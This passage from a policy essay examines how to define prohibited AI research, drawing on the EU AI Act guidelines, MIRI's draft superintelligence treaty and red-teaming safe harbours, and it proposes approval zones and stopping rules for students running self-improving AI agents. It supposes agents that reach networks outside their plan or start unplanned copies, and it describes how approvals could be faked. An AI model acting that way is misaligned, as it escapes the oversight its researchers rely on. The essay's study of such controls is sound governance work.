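Each pair changes roughly one fact, so readers can see which fact matters. A long definition rarely does this as well. The biosafety staff in Reno wanted cases like these. The pairs also show what each prohibition misses. For example, a shopper might object to live face recognition just as much when the police haven't asked for it.

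The Commission also addresses a loophole in another ban, which covers building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images. A company might collect images of one group of people, then another, and claim that each search was targeted. The Commission would treat this as prohibited if the end result was functionally the same as indiscriminate collection.

Companies can't rely completely on the examples. The guidelines are not binding, the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the law means, and the Commission describes the examples as "merely indicative". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice outside the ban may still break another law, such as the EU's data protection rules. The Commission also published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect. Fines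 didn't become possible until August, but a careful company would have wanted the examples while it was designing its product.

### Restricting progress in AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with rules for AI research itself. Under the treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and prevent "prohibited" research.

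The restricted topics include more efficient AI chips, ways of training models outside monitored facilities, and better methods for training general-purpose AI. The first two are fairly easy to recognise. The third covers methods that would "significantly increase" a model's abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs. A researcher can't tell before starting whether a method will do either, because most ideas for better methods fail and a few work far better than anyone expected.

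Scher and colleagues pair this article with limits that are easier to observe. The treaty would ban very large training runs, and inspectors would check that medium-sized ones used only techniques on an approved list. It would also presume that anyone who developed AI beyond the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent. The student's eight processors would be few enough to stay outside a monitored facility. But Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips could reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days, so a training run on eight of them would need advance approval if it lasted more than about two weeks.

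The treaty encourages application-specific research, such as medical diagnosis, and this probably covers an agent that improves small image classifiers. An agent that looked for better ways to train any neural network would be much harder to classify. The penalties could also frighten people outside laboratories, since governments would have to stop anyone from teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better methods would otherwise let developers reach the same abilities with less and less computing.

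Its most useful provision for an individual researcher would require the technical body to answer questions about where the boundary lay. A national agency would also have a secure system for reporting and containing restricted discoveries made by accident.

### Help with doubtful cases

Some projects will remain doubtful under any definition. For these, researchers could ask for an advance ruling, which is a written answer, given before the work starts, that binds whoever enforces the rule. The ruling needs a deadline because a student can't wait 29 months, as the coronavirus team did. The MIRI treaty doesn't set one. American drug regulators already have such a deadline. A company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after submitting its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold.

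The workload would be manageable for a small field. If researchers sent in 110 questions a year, one for each paper at the ICLR workshop, and each took ten hours to answer, the total would be 1,100 hours, well under one person's working year. The office could publish its answers without names or sensitive details, gradually building a set of examples of permitted and prohibited research.

If silence after the deadline counts as approval, an overworked office might let a dangerous experiment through, and if it counts as refusal, the office can stop a project by ignoring it. One compromise is to let the researcher run a safer version that the criteria already permit while waiting for permission to run the rest.

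Safe harbours deal with the fear of punishment. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers who test their models for dangerous flaws, or suspend their accounts, provided the researchers act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing the results. The proposal covers tests of existing systems rather than attempts to build new ones, but a funder could make the same promise to a researcher who described a project accurately and kept to the plan. A dated plan would be a better condition than "good faith", which is itself a standard.

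A stopping rule covers results that nobody expected. The July 2026 pathogen policy has one, but scientists can still face a penalty for failing to recognise the danger. Complying would be easier if the rule named specific events, and scientists would have more reason to report if reporting on time protected them.

Expiry dates can also limit mistakes made in a hurry. Under the MIRI treaty, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The European Commission promises to review its guidelines as soon as necessary but gives no date.

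### A draft for the student

The criteria below are an illustration, and no university, funder or government has adopted them. They apply to anyone who wants an AI agent to run machine-learning experiments. Four definitions come first:

- A *change* is a new version of the agent's code, or one training run of the agent with a fixed recipe.
- The agent *designs* a change if it writes or chooses any of the code, data or settings.
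- *Approval* means that a named person reads a description of that particular change and accepts it before it takes effect. Nobody can approve a year of changes in advance.
- The *list* names models that a public testing body has found able to complete research tasks that take a skilled person a day. Modified versions count as listed, and so does any newly released model until the body has tested it.

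The student then checks the zones from the top.

| Zone | Which projects belong here | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start | The agent will design changes to itself, a copy or its replacement; these will take effect without approval; and the starting model is on the list | Redesigns the project |
| Ask first | Any other project in which the agent will design changes to itself, a copy or its replacement; train general-purpose language models; have access to the internet or extra computing; or work without anyone reading its logs each working day | Sends in the plan and receives a written answer within 15 working days |
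| Clear to start | Everything else | Keeps a dated copy of the plan and begins |

The stopping rule for every project would require the student to halt the agent and report within a day if the agent got into a network, file or account outside the plan, or started a run or copy the plan didn't include. If the agent found a training method that at least halved the computing needed for the same result, the student would have to ask before publishing it. A student who kept to the plan and reported on time would face no penalty. The testing body would update the list every three months. The criteria would lapse after a year unless somebody renewed them, and each written answer would last a year.

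Suppose the agent in the student's original plan works only on small image classifiers and has no internet access, and the student reads the logs every morning. The student may then start the project. The student may also train the agent by reinforcement learning, even though this alters the model thousands of times, because a person wrote the training recipe and the whole run counts as one change.

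If the student plans to feed the agent's discoveries back into its own training and approve each change, the project moves to "ask first". If the loop would run overnight without approval, the answer depends on whether the starting model is on the list. A strong open-weight model probably would be, in which case the student must not start. The student can work this out in a few minutes from the plan and the list.

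**The criteria can flag a harmless project.** Suppose the student builds a tiny model from scratch to recognise handwritten digits, and has it set its own learning rate (how much it adjusts itself at each step) and retrain every night on a laptop with no internet connection. Almost nobody would think this dangerous, but the student has to ask the office because the model designs changes to itself. This false positive delays the project by up to three weeks, though the student can run a version with hand-chosen settings in the meantime. If the office publishes its answer as an example, the next student with a similar model won't have to ask.

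**The criteria can miss a dangerous project.** Suppose the agent never touches its own code or training. It looks for better ways to train small image classifiers, and the student reads the logs every day, so the criteria allow the project to start. In month eight, the agent finds a method that cuts the computing needed to train any neural network to a tenth. That equals about two years of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold improvement each year. If the student publishes the method, a large laboratory could use it to build a far more capable system.

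The stopping rule might catch this before publication, but not before the discovery. The student might also never test the method on anything larger than a classifier, or might tell a friend at a company about it. A rule-maker could move every search for better training methods into "ask first", but that category would then include a large part of machine learning. The draft allows this false negative so that most ordinary research stays out of review. Somebody who expects an intelligence explosion soon could reasonably consider that the wrong tradeoff.

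### Objections to the draft

People would try to get around these criteria. A laboratory could call each new version of the agent a separate project, or have a supervisor approve changes without reading them. Counting replacements and copies as the same agent addresses the first, and a test like the Commission's, which asks whether the end result is functionally the same, would catch cleverer variants. That test requires judgement, so it would make the rule less certain for people close to the line, though not for a student whose agent never changes itself.

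Unread approvals are easier to detect. If an agent proposes 200 changes a night and each takes five minutes to read, a supervisor would need nearly 17 hours a day to read them all. With a limit of 20 changes per supervisor per day, the reading would take 100 minutes, and compliance with the limit would be easy to check from the logs. A supervisor could still approve all 20 without reading them, but the loop would run at a tenth of the speed.

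An unlisted model could also become much stronger during a project, which is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by ability, but they limit them by computing instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They also note that progress is uneven, and cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

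The office could therefore allow an unlisted model to change itself on the condition that the student runs the testing body's benchmark every week and stops if the agent reaches the score of the weakest listed model. Weekly testing would still miss a sudden jump between two tests, and any ability that the benchmark doesn't measure. Testing after every change would be safer, and would be practical if the tests were short.

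Malicious people can also learn what to try from a published red line. This objection is serious for pathogens, where a detailed list of prohibited experiments might give them ideas. It is weaker against this draft, because researchers have already published many papers on agents that improve themselves. The draft's list of models also reveals little that would help them, since anyone can compare benchmark scores.

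The office might have to keep more sensitive written answers private, but secrecy hurts researchers who want to obey. Scher and colleagues mention a 1951 American law under which the government can forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions after they apply for a patent, when they have already done the work. An office could reduce this problem by publishing the category and the answer and withholding only the technical details.

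The biggest practical difficulty is that the office doesn't exist. A student can ask a supervisor, and an engineer at Anthropic can ask the company's policy officer, but somebody working alone at home may have nobody to ask. Scher and colleagues want national agencies to build relationships with researchers near the boundary. That seems feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff they estimate work at the top AI companies, but much less so for the millions, perhaps tens of millions, of people they think have basic technical knowledge of AI.

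A university committee or a government AI institute could start by giving non-binding advice to anyone who asked. The advice couldn't guarantee protection from prosecution or from another funder's penalties, but it would be evidence that the researcher had tried to comply. Companies can learn a good deal from the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding either.

Researchers can use the top and bottom zones without an office, as long as somebody maintains the list. For a project in the middle zone, a researcher who gets no answer can turn off the agent's internet access, keep it away from its own code and training, limit it to narrow models, and read its logs every day. With those restrictions the project is clear to start, though for some researchers it would no longer be the project they wanted.
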